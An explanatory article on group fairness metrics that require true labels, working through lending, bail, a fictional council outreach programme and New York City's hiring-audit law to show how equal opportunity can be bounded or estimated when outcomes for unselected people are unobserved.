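# Group fairness metrics that need true labels, and how to evaluate them when outcomes are unobserved

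## The metrics and the data each one needs

A group fairness metric is a number that compares how a decision treats two or more groups of people, most often groups that discrimination law protects, such as racial groups or the sexes. The decision might be whether a bank grants a loan, a judge detains a defendant, or a welfare office contacts a household. An auditor uses records of these decisions to calculate a rate for each group and reports the difference. The simplest metric requires only these records. Equal opportunity and equalised odds, two of the most widely studied metrics, also require a fact about each person, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan or a household needs help. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but it usually does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

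### Four cells and five rates

D is the decision, with D = 1 for a person whom the decision-maker selects (hires, contacts, flags, lends to) and D = 0 for everyone else. A is the group, 0 or 1. With more than two groups, the same comparisons apply to each pair. Y is the true label, the fact that the decision should track, with Y = 1 for yes and Y = 0 for no. Crossing D with Y sorts each group's members into the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix.

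| | Selected (D = 1) | Not selected (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | True positives (TP) | False negatives (FN) |
| Y = 0 | False positives (FP) | True negatives (TN) |

A positive label (Y = 1) can mark a good or a bad outcome. In lending it marks someone who would repay, while in a parole model it may mark someone who goes on to commit a crime.

Five rates come out of the table, each worked out separately for each group:

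- The selection rate is the share of the group that the decision-maker selects: (TP + FP) ÷ everyone.
- The base rate is the share of the group whose true label is 1, selected or not: (TP + FN) ÷ everyone.
- The true positive rate is the share selected among people whose true label is 1: TP ÷ (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate is the share selected among people whose true label is 0: FP ÷ (FP + TN).
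- Precision is the share of the selected people whose true label is 1: TP ÷ (TP + FP). Much of the literature calls it positive predictive value.

Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, work through an example with 100 loan applicants, 60 in an orange group and 40 in a blue one. The lender selects the applicants it predicts will repay. (The paper's prose swaps the two false positive rates; the figures below follow from its counts.)

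| | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 28 | 8 |
| False positives | 8 | 4 |
| False negatives | 12 | 12 |
| True negatives | 12 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 36/60 = 0.60 | 12/40 = 0.30 |
| Base rate | 40/60 = 0.67 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Precision | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

For their example, Garg and colleagues stipulate how many members of each group would repay if all of them got loans. Real lenders don't have that number because they don't give everyone a loan.

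### Four ways of being equal

Each fairness metric requires one or two of these rates to be equal across groups. In the formulas, P(D = 1 | A = 0) is the probability that a member of group 0 is selected. Any other condition after the bar restricts the probability to members who meet it.

Demographic parity is equality of selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity is equality of true positive rates:

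P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Equalised odds adds equality of false positive rates to that:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Predictive parity is equality of precision:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1)

Exact equality almost never holds in data, so auditors report the gap between groups. The lender in the loan example fails all four tests, with gaps of 0.30 in selection rate, 0.30 in true positive rate, 0.20 in false positive rate and 0.11 in precision.

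Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They describe equal opportunity as requiring that people who pay back their loans had the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds also requires equal selection rates across groups among people whose label is 0. A rule that selects exactly the people with Y = 1 always satisfies both definitions, but it can violate demographic parity. If 67 per cent of one group would repay and 50 per cent of the other, a lender using this rule would violate demographic parity by approving the two groups at different rates.

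*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) sorts the definitions by what each one holds fixed. Equal opportunity and equalised odds hold the outcome fixed and compare decisions. Mitchell and colleagues consider this closer to the view of the people being judged, since someone who would have repaid a loan wants to know whether they had the same chance of getting one as others who would have repaid. Predictive parity holds the decision fixed and compares outcomes. This is closer to the lender's view, because on the day of the decision the lender knows its own prediction but not the outcome. Demographic parity does not use the outcome.

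### Which cells each metric uses

This sorting also settles what data an auditor has to find.

| Metric | Counts it uses in each group | Whose true labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | TP + FP as one total, and group size | Nobody's |
| Predictive parity | TP and FP separately | The selected |
| Equal opportunity | TP and FN | The selected and the unselected |
| Equalised odds | All four cells | The selected and the unselected |

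Hardt and colleagues point out that their definitions can be checked using only the joint distribution of decision, group and true outcome. With two groups, this distribution has eight cells, four for each group. They assume that the analyst knows the distribution, which is reasonable in their paper because they work with labelled data. Most of the trouble in applying the metrics to real decisions comes from using the definitions where that assumption doesn't hold.

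Demographic parity doesn't require true labels. The auditor only needs to know how many people in each group the decision-maker selected, not how many of them were true or false positives. Even so, in Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for measuring fairness, the function for the demographic parity difference takes a list of true labels as an argument, just as the function for equalised odds does. The summary in Fairlearn's guide to these functions, *Common fairness metrics*, notes that for demographic parity "true values are ignored", and a code comment in the online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* makes the same point. A user could fill the list with zeros and get the same answer. But because the functions take the same inputs, a newcomer may well conclude that an organisation without labels can compute none of the metrics, or that one with a column called "true label" can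 compute them all.

People choose demographic parity partly because it needs no labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes it as especially salient where reliable ground truth is hard to obtain, and gives employment, credit and criminal justice as examples. Whether equal selection rates are the right goal in those fields is a separate question.

Precision requires outcomes only for the people a model selects. Once its loans have run their course, a lender can test predictive parity by comparing the shares of orange and blue borrowers who repaid. Garg and colleagues conclude by noting that when loans go only to applicants whom the model expects to repay, the lender observes true and false positives but not true or false negatives. It therefore can't calculate the true positive rate, while precision is "readily observable". They suggest that what a decision-maker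 can observe may guide the choice of metric. This is sensible as a remark about convenience, but it would be a poor reason to ignore the creditworthy people whom the lender turned away, who count as false negatives and are left out of precision.

True and false positive rates also require the right-hand column of the confusion matrix. The denominator of the true positive rate includes the false negatives, who would have repaid but were rejected, and that of the false positive rate includes the true negatives. Dropping these people because their labels are missing makes the result useless for equal opportunity. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap on accepted people alone is always zero, because if the data contain only selected people, the share selected among those with Y = 1 is 100 per cent in every group. In the loan example,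 all 28 orange repayers and all 8 blue repayers in the lender's books got loans, so the measured gap is zero, while the true gap is 0.30.

In some settings, outcomes are observed only for people who were not selected. If "selected" means detained, for example, the judge never finds out whether a selected defendant would have come back to court. The simplest remedy is to reverse the coding, counting release as selection and good conduct as Y = 1. Everything above then applies unchanged.

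### The base-rate identity

The gap in the data is smaller than it looks. Take one group and consider the share of its members who are true positives, that is, people whom the decision-maker selected and whose true label is 1. There are two ways to reach this share. Start from the selection rate and multiply by precision, or start from the base rate and multiply by the true positive rate. Both products equal TP ÷ everyone, so

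selection rate × precision = base rate × true positive rate

and, dividing by the base rate,

true positive rate = selection rate × precision ÷ base rate.

The same steps for people whose label is 0 give

false positive rate = selection rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − base rate).

For the orange applicants, the first formula gives 0.60 × 0.78 ÷ 0.67 = 0.70, the correct value. The formula also holds on real data. COMPAS is a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and a public data set records the scores and later arrests of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter of course notes, calculates the rates by counting defendants scored as medium or high risk as selected. Among Black defendants, the selection rate is 0.576, precision is 0.650 and the base rate is 0.523. The formula gives a true positive rate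 of 0.716, which differs from the directly counted rate of 0.715 only because of rounding.

A lender that has records only of its own loans knows the selection rate in each group, because it knows whom it lent to, and the precision, because it knows who repaid. It lacks only the base rate, the share of all applicants in the group who would have repaid. With the base rate for each group, it can use the identity to calculate the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and so test both equal opportunity and equalised odds. It does not need to know which of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

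Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) use this reduction to study New York City judges in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. They show that comparing how judges treat white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct requires estimating only the average misconduct risk in each racial group. Estimating these two averages is still hard, but it is far easier than guessing a label for every person in detention.

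Dividing one group's identity by the other's shows that the ratio of the two true positive rates depends on the base rates only through their ratio. Orange true positives make up 0.47 of the orange group and blue ones 0.20 of the blue group, so equal opportunity would hold if the orange base rate were 2.33 times the blue one (in the stipulated figures, it is 1.33 times). An error that inflates both base rates in the same proportion therefore leaves the ratio of true positive rates unchanged, although it changes the difference between them. An error in only one group's base rate changes the ratio too. Auditors who have to estimate base rates should therefore worry most about errors that affect one group's estimate more than the other's.

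### Rules that nobody has used yet

The shortcut works only if outcomes are known for all the selected people, or a representative sample of them, and the rule under study is the one actually used to select them. The second condition fails whenever an organisation tests a new algorithm on old records, which organisations often want to do.

Suppose the lender in the example considers a looser rule for orange applicants, which would keep its 36 borrowers and add ten of the 24 applicants it refused. Suppose it also knows the true base rate, 40 in 60. Since 28 of the 40 applicants who would repay are already borrowers, the lender can calculate that the other 12 are among the 24 it refused. But it doesn't know how many of those 12 are among the ten it would add. The new rule could therefore have from 28 to 38 true positives, and a true positive rate from 0.70 to 0.95. Its precision is also unknown,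 although the lender could calculate the old rule's precision directly from its borrowers' repayments.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) sets this out for algorithms that recommend which defendants to release. Two numbers are missing for each group, the base rate and the share of the group that both has label 1 and is recommended for release. When the algorithm's recommendations match the judge's decisions, the second can be calculated from the records and only the base rates are missing, which is the case the identity covers. The same holds for a new rule that is strictly tighter than the old one, because everyone it selects already has a label. Economists say that data and assumptions identify a quantity when together they fix it at one value. For a rule that selects people whom nobody selected before, knowing the base rates is not enough to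 identify the true positive rate.

### Why equal precision cannot stand in for equal error rates

Since precision is so much easier to observe, it would be handy if equal precision implied equal error rates. It generally implies the opposite. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties the rates together in one equation, which also follows from dividing the second formula above by the first:

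false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, the first factor differs between them and the second does not, so their true positive rates and false positive rates cannot both be equal unless the classifier makes no false positives or finds no true positives. This conflict was behind the public dispute over COMPAS in 2016. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label (0.423 against 0.220 in the Stanford figures). Northpointe, the company that built the score, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate in both groups (0.650 against 0.595). Both calculations were correct, which was possible because the base rates differed (0.523 against 0.391). Equal opportunity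 alone is compatible with predictive parity, as Garg and colleagues show, but the false positive rates then have to differ. A lender that finds equal precision in its records therefore learns little about its true positive rates, but if base rates differ, it can conclude that it does not satisfy equalised odds.

### How labels fail

All of this assumes that Y could in principle be recorded correctly for each person. That assumption can fail in several ways, and more than one can occur in the same data set.

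Labels may exist only for people who received one of the two decisions. These are called selective labels. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures from such records can be most misleading in the cases that matter most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

A record may also hold a proxy label, which stands in for the true one. The COMPAS data record arrests, and Chouldechova cautions that her results could mislead if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. In the FBI statistics she cites, police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. The synthetic hiring data in *Group Fairness Metrics*, a piece of teaching material, also use a proxy. Their ground truth is "hired", which records the employer's decision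 and is weak evidence of who could have done the job.

Sometimes the decision itself changes the label, so the label has to be a potential outcome, meaning what would happen to the person under a stated decision. For example, whether a person repays may depend on the terms of the loan, and someone who never borrowed may have no repayment outcome at all. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish the latter case from one where the label exists but is hidden.

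Finally, there may be too few labels. Each true or false positive rate uses only the members of a group who had one of the two outcomes, so its sample can be much smaller than the group. In Fairlearn's guide, a toy dataset of 18 records in three groups gives an equalised odds difference of 1.0, the largest possible value. That is the difference between the false positive rates of two groups, one with two people whose true label is 0 and the other with one.

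## Contact or no contact: an example in numbers

Imagine a council that offers help to struggling households and has to choose which ones to contact. The case is invented, so the true answer is available from the start and every method can be checked against it. The council serves two groups, A and B, of 1,000 households each. In A, 200 households need help; in B, 300 do. The council contacts 200 households in each group, and its caseworkers find that 120 of the 200 need help, in A and in B alike. Nobody at the council learns anything about the other 800 in either group. (Contact here reveals need without altering it, whereas in child protection the decision itself can change the outcome.)

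| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted, needs help (TP) | 120 | 120 |
| Contacted, no need (FP) | 80 | 80 |
| Not contacted, needs help (FN) | 80 | 180 |
| Not contacted, no need (TN) | 720 | 620 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Base rate | 20% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 11% |

The council satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity exactly but misses equal opportunity by 20 percentage points. A household in need has a 60 per cent chance of hearing from the council if it belongs to A and a 40 per cent chance if it belongs to B.

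The council has only the first two of the four counts, and these are identical for A and B. Any method that treats the two groups alike must therefore give the same result for both. To find the gap, the council needs to know or assume something different about the uncontacted households in A than about those in B.

The true positive rate is a sensible metric to compare in a programme like this. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, chose it for a unit of the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office that wanted to prepare social service plans for people likely to return with a new misdemeanour case. They reasoned that wrongly passing over a person deprives them of help, while wrongly flagging someone just gives staff some unneeded preparation. The unit could handle about 150 people, and 18,374 returned within six months, so even a perfect model would have reached fewer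 than 1 per cent of them. The unit could still check whether the few it reached were spread across racial groups in proportion to need. Hispanic people were underrepresented. Evening out the true positive rates on a list of the same length lowered precision only from 72.7 to 70.7 per cent.

The council could make a similar correction. If precision stayed at 60 per cent, moving 40 contacts from A to B would bring both true positive rates to 48 per cent. But Rodolfa and colleagues could measure their gap because the city records new bookings and cases for everyone, flagged or not, whereas the council has no such record of need.

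### Why contacted households alone always give 100 per cent

The lender in the loan example could not find its gap in its own books, and the council cannot find its gap among contacted households. Keeping only those households adds D = 1 to the right of the bar in the definition of the true positive rate:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, D = 1) = 1.

The true positive rate here is 120 out of 120 in each group, and the gap is zero as long as each group has at least one contacted household in need. The false positive rate is also equal, at 80 out of 80 in each group, so the council would also appear to satisfy equalised odds.

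Valdrighi and colleagues prove this in a proposition that also covers two other measures, qualification parity (equal base rates) and accuracy parity (equal shares of decisions that match the true label). For all three measures, a zero gap among accepted people does not guarantee a zero gap in the whole population. In the council example, all three gaps are zero among contacted households but not across all households. Among contacted households, 60 per cent in each group need help, and accuracy is also 60 per cent because a contact is correct when the household needs help. Across all households, the base rates are 20 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B, and the council's decisions are correct for 84 per cent of A and 74 per cent of B.

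The gap in true positive rates is always zero when calculated on accepted applicants only, so an algorithm can't learn to reduce the true gap from it. Valdrighi and colleagues trained three existing algorithms to limit this calculated gap in a simulated lending market. The true gaps ended up between 0.30 and 0.41, similar to the 0.38 of an algorithm trained only to increase the lender's reward. When the researchers also gave one of the three algorithms the true labels of rejected applicants, its true gap fell from 0.37 to 0.05.

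### Counting the uncontacted as "no need"

The same error is harder to notice if the database field for "needs help" defaults to "no" until a caseworker changes it. All 800 uncontacted households in each group then count as true negatives, and the true positive rate is 120 ÷ (120 + 0), again 100 per cent. The false positive rate is now 80 ÷ 880, or 9 per cent, in both groups. This version may be more dangerous, because the confusion matrix has no empty column to show that outcomes are missing, and 9 per cent looks believable.

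This problem closely resembles what medical researchers call verification bias, which arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to get the definitive examination. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that if only patients who test positive get that examination, the study will overestimate sensitivity (the medical name for the true positive rate) and underestimate specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same two errors in studies that leave out unverified patients. Leaving out all the uncontacted households is the extreme case, in which sensitivity comes out at 100 per cent instead of 60 or 40, and specificity at zero instead of about 90.

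### What the records can rule out

A more honest approach is to let the missing labels take every possible value. If u is the share of uncontacted households that need help, then in either group

true positive rate = 120 ÷ (120 + 800u).

With u = 0 the rate is 100 per cent, and with u = 1 it is 120 ÷ 920, or 13 per cent. Without assumptions, these are the bounds for both A and B, so the gap could be anything from 87 points in favour of A to 87 points in favour of B.

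Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied this reasoning early in the pandemic, when laboratories had tested about 0.5 per cent of people in Illinois, 1.7 per cent in New York and 1.2 per cent in Italy. Without an assumption about untested people, the bounds on the infection rate are at least as wide as the untested share of the population, which was more than 98 per cent in all three places. They therefore assumed that infection was at most as common among untested people as among tested ones, which they call testing monotonicity. They found this credible because people generally needed symptoms or a known exposure to get a test. Using this assumption and others about the tests' accuracy, they estimated that between 0.1 and 51.7 per cent of people in Illinois and between 0.8 and 64.5 per cent in New York had been infected by 6 April.

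The council can borrow the assumption that need is no higher among uncontacted households than among contacted ones, where it is 60 per cent. It has then missed at most 480 households in need per group, so the true positive rate is at least 120 ÷ 600, or 20 per cent. The assumption is plausible if the council contacts households that show signs of trouble, but less so if the worst-off families have dropped out of the records it uses to choose. It holds in the example, where need among uncontacted households is 10 per cent in A and 22.5 per cent in B, but it raises the lower bound only from 13 to 20 per cent.

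A stricter limit on u would narrow both intervals, but they would remain identical if the limit were the same for both groups. The council could conclude that B is worse served only if its upper limit on u in A were below its lower limit on u in B.

Outside statistics could supply this. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) uses the known prevalence of a disease to improve risk estimates for patients whom doctors never tested. For the council, a single figure covering both groups would not be enough. Suppose a survey finds that 25 per cent of all 2,000 households need help, which is 500 households, and the council has found 240 of them. If the other 260 were all in B, the true positive rates would be 100 per cent in A and 32 per cent in B. If they were all in A, the rates would be reversed. Separate figures of 20 and 30 per cent for the two groups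 would determine both true positive rates through the base-rate identity.

Bounds are harder to derive for a rule that would select new people, like the lender's looser rule, because its number of true positives is also partly unknown. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) derives bounds on the gap in true positive rates. These bounds contain the true gap but may be wider than the data and assumptions require, because the gap is a difference between two ratios that both depend on missing labels.

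Even when the bounds are wide, the records can sometimes establish which of two rules is better. Liu and colleagues study a case in which accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal selection rates. Sometimes the records show that an existing rule falls short of the best attainable trade-off between the two, whatever the missing labels are. Liu and colleagues then construct a single alternative rule that, for every possible set of missing labels, improves accuracy in both groups without widening the gap in selection rates. This is easier because selection rates don't depend on labels. If fairness meant equal opportunity, the missing labels would affect both accuracy and fairness.

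### A proxy that works better in one group

The council might instead use a stand-in for the missing labels, such as referrals from schools and doctors. Suppose every referred household needs help, but the referrals cover 90 per cent of the households in A that need help and weren't contacted, and only 50 per cent of those in B. The council would then count 72 of the 80 missed households in A and 90 of the 180 in B.

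The apparent true positive rates are 120 ÷ 192, or 62.5 per cent, in A and 120 ÷ 210, or 57.1 per cent, in B. The gap appears to be about 5 points rather than 20, and an auditor could easily dismiss it as minor.

The size of the distortion follows a simple rule:

apparent true positive rate = true positive rate × (true base rate ÷ recorded base rate).

The factor is 200 ÷ 192 in A and 300 ÷ 210 in B. Valdrighi and colleagues derive the same factor for labels that a model fills in. Lenders can fill in labels this way for the applicants they refused.

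If the referrals covered less than 40 per cent of the uncontacted need in B, the council would record fewer missed households there than in A, and B would seem the better served group. Equal coverage would still distort the rates. At 50 per cent coverage in both groups, the apparent rates are 75 per cent in A and 57 per cent in B. The 18-point gap is close to the truth, but both rates are far too high because the record omits half of the uncontacted households in need while including all 120 known cases in each group.

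Unequal coverage is common in records that depend on people coming forward. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) examined heat and hot water complaints to 311, New York City's non-emergency line. It found that, among buildings in similar physical condition, residents' use of the line varied with their socioeconomic status, household characteristics and language proficiency.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports to measure such differences without knowing how many problems went unreported. Once someone has reported a fallen tree, the city knows the tree exists. The number of further reports, divided by the time over which the city could have received them, estimates how readily people in that neighbourhood report. For comparable problems with street trees, the reporting rate was three times as high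 in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. In New York, reporting rates also rose with income, education and the white share of the population.

If several people can refer the same household, repeat referrals might let the council estimate coverage in each group in a similar way. It could then divide 72 by 0.9 and 90 by 0.5 to recover the true counts of 80 and 180. But the method assumes that every problem would attract reports if it lasted long enough. A family that nobody would ever refer would generate no reports, so the council would have to find it some other way.

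### Following up a random sample

The council can estimate u most directly by visiting a random sample of the uncontacted households. The share of the sample in need is the estimate of u, and the formula above converts it into a true positive rate. Because the council already knows the label of every contacted household, all the statistical uncertainty comes from estimating u.

The usual textbook interval for a share, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend two alternatives for small samples, one of which is the Wilson interval. If x of n sampled households need help, p = x ÷ n and z = 1.96, the ends of the 95 per cent Wilson interval are

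[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Suppose the samples come out as close as whole numbers allow to the true shares of 10 and 22.5 per cent.

| Sampled per group | Group | Found in need | Interval for u | Interval for true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | 5 | 4–21% | 41–78% |
| 50 | B | 11 | 13–35% | 30–54% |
| 400 | A | 40 | 7–13% | 53–67% |
| 400 | B | 90 | 19–27% | 36–45% |

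With 50 households per group, the two intervals for the true positive rate overlap. Overlap doesn't prove that the gap could be zero, so the council should also calculate an interval for the gap. One method takes the distances from the two estimates to the relevant ends of their intervals, adds their squares, and takes the square root. This gives an interval from −4 to 40 points, which includes zero. With 400 per group, the two separate intervals no longer overlap, and the interval for the gap is 12 to 28 points. About 200 per group would also have separated the two intervals if the counts had again been near their expected values.

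Lawyers who search millions of documents for evidence have the same problem, because they can't read everything the search left out. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain no relevant ones, which makes the search look perfect. People who evaluate their own searches therefore have a reason to keep the sample small. If the council visited ten households per group, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of finding no need in A, and an 8 per cent chance in B. Small samples can also make the estimate too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, the true rate is 25 per cent and the average estimate is 31 per cent.

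The formula above is for an unlimited population, but a sample of 400 leaves only half of the 800 households unknown. The standard finite population correction narrows the interval to roughly 55–65 per cent for A and 37–43 per cent for B.

These results depend on the sampled households responding. Suppose that a fifth of the 400 in each group never respond, and that the share in need among those who do respond matches the true share. In A, 32 households report a need and 80 remain unknown, so the true positive rate could be anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent, before allowing for sampling error. In B the range is 28 to 45 per cent. The ranges overlap again, and visiting more households would not help unless a larger share of them responded. A council with a limited budget may do better to visit fewer households and return to those that didn't respond.

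The council could make its estimate more accurate without making more visits. Webber notes that estimates improve when the unretrieved documents are divided into strata and sampled more heavily where the share of relevant ones is neither very low nor very high. The council could do the same with households, using a risk score to form the strata. Another method, from *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025), combines a small random sample of labelled cases with a large number of unlabelled ones. It fits a model to the labelled cases in each group, predicts the outcome for the unlabelled cases, and averages the predictions. As long as the model includes the original score and decision, the estimates approach the true values in large samples even if the model's form is wrong. In audits using health records and medical images, the method cut the variance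 by about half, roughly what doubling the labelled sample would achieve. The labelled cases must be a random sample, so the council would have to apply the method within the uncontacted group rather than train the model on the households it had chosen to contact.

### The cost of looking, and the duty to act

Following up 400 households per group means 800 visits, twice as many as the programme makes. Caseworkers would find about 130 households in need, a success rate of 16 per cent compared with the programme's 60 per cent. The council would otherwise have left these families without help, and the programme's success rate does not measure how many such families it misses. Some managers will still see the visits as a waste of caseworkers' time.

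The burden on the people visited depends on what a check involves. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* suggests giving the definitive examination to a random sample of patients with negative tests, which must be large enough to include an adequate number of false negatives. In its heart-disease example, doctors had verified only 97 of 6,745 patients with negative tests, but verifying more would expose people with no sign of disease to discomfort and possible complications. An unexpected offer of help imposes much less on people, though some families will still find a council visit intrusive. Random checks by tax and welfare authorities are more demanding, because people may have to produce documents and defend a claim.

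Finding a need creates an obligation to respond to it. The paediatricians Garg, Boynton-Jarrett and Dworkin (2016) argued that screening people without the capacity to link them to treatment is "ineffective and, arguably, unethical" (quoted in *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Social Risks and Social Needs Concordance*). Byhoff and Gottlieb replied in *When there is value in asking* that this view undermines the benefits of asking patients about their circumstances. Neonatal intensive care staff also disagreed in *Addressing Health-Related Social Needs and Mental Health Needs*. Some thought that uncovering needs without acting on them could stigmatise and harm families, while others said that a social worker who couldn't solve a housing problem could still suggest first steps or adjust the family's care.

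Unlike a clinic with nowhere to refer people, the council already runs a programme of help, so it can make the same offer to every sampled household in need. It should budget for about 130 extra offers before the visits begin. If it can afford only 16, it can sample 50 households per group, but it probably won't be able to tell whether the rule treats the two groups differently. In the audit, each household that the follow-up finds in need still counts as a false negative of the original rule, even after the council has helped it.

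## Hiring audits in New York City that compare selection rates only

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, in force since July 2023, requires audits of software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Auditors compare how often the software selects people of each sex and race, so they don't need true labels showing who could have done the job.

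### What the law requires

Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. This notification must explain how to request a different selection process, but the rule doesn't require the employer to offer one.

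The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including human judgment. It does not cover a score that carries the same weight as the interview and the references.

The auditor normally works with records of the tool's real use, which may come from several employers. The auditor may use test data only when there are too few records. The audit must cover the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. These categories come from the EEO-1 form, which larger employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

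### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

For example, a tool might screen 300 applicants for one job, 200 from group A and 100 from group B. If it advances 60 from A (30 per cent) and 27 from B (27 per cent), the impact ratio for B is 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.90.

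Some tools only give scores and leave the employer to decide how many people to interview. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median. Suppose 110 of the 200 applicants from A and 40 of the 100 from B score above the median. The scoring rates are 55 and 40 per cent, and the impact ratio is 0.73. The same tool looks worse on this measure than on selection rates because the employer's cutoff was not the median. The reverse can also happen, since two groups may have equal scoring rates even when nearly all the top scorers come from one of them.

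Federal guidelines from 1978 contain a similar test, the four-fifths rule. Under it, an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule together with a test of statistical significance, which divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error and requires a result of at least 1.96. In the example, the scoring rates differ by 2.4 standard errors and the selection rates by 0.5, so only the scores would count as evidence of adverse impact.

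The city describes its calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines, but its rule sets no minimum ratio. One of its worked examples, for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that publishes such a figure has met the audit requirement and can keep using the tool, although the figure may help someone who sues for discrimination. A Local Law 144 audit therefore has no formal pass or fail result, but people who say a tool passed usually mean that every ratio is at least 0.8.

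Even that standard is erratic for small groups. In another of the city's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but they must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and rate.

### Why an employer cannot test equal opportunity

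In hiring, Y = 1 means an applicant would do the job well. The employer in the example can't test equal opportunity, because it will never see the 213 rejected applicants at work. If it has only a few posts to fill, it won't see most of the 87 who advanced at work either.

Suppose that 80 applicants from A and 40 from B would do the job well, which is 40 per cent of each group, and that the tool advances 48 of the 80 and 12 of the 40. The true positive rate is 60 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B. A capable applicant from B is half as likely to advance as one from A, even though the impact ratio is 0.90.

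Dividing the base-rate identity for B by the one for A shows how the two figures can be so far apart:

ratio of true positive rates = impact ratio × ratio of precisions ÷ ratio of base rates.

Precision is 48 ÷ 60 = 80 per cent in A and 12 ÷ 27 = 44 per cent in B, a ratio of 0.56. The base rates are equal, so the ratio of true positive rates is 0.90 × 0.56 ÷ 1 = 0.50. The city's audit measures only the impact ratio, which the employer could use to judge equal opportunity only if the ratio of precisions matched the ratio of base rates.

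Companies that build these tools often lack the label as well. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor that assessed applicants through online games. For each client, pymetrics had at least 50 current employees in a role play the games, then trained a model to distinguish them from random people in its database. A high score therefore means that an applicant played like current employees. The researchers had no independent measure of applicant quality, so they could not tell whether rejected applicants would have been good at the jobs.

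An employer could adapt the council's follow-up method and interview a random sample of the applicants its tool screened out. Passing an interview is only a proxy for doing the job well, but the results would give the employer some evidence about the applicants it rejected. Local Law 144 permits this extra work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules require no assessment beyond the prescribed figures and leave the auditor to decide how to interpret the evidence.

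### The case for comparing selection rates

Supporters of demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, often cite the poor quality of employers' labels. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, consider a model that ranks résumés by predicting the appraisal scores of current employees. Appraisals capture only part of what makes a good employee, and managers may rate some groups unfairly. If they do, true positive rates based on those appraisals are also distorted. A capable woman whom managers would underrate is recorded as Y = 0, so rejecting people like her doesn't lower the tool's measured true positive rate for women, and equal opportunity doesn't detect the problem. Comparing selection rates would still show that the tool advances fewer women.

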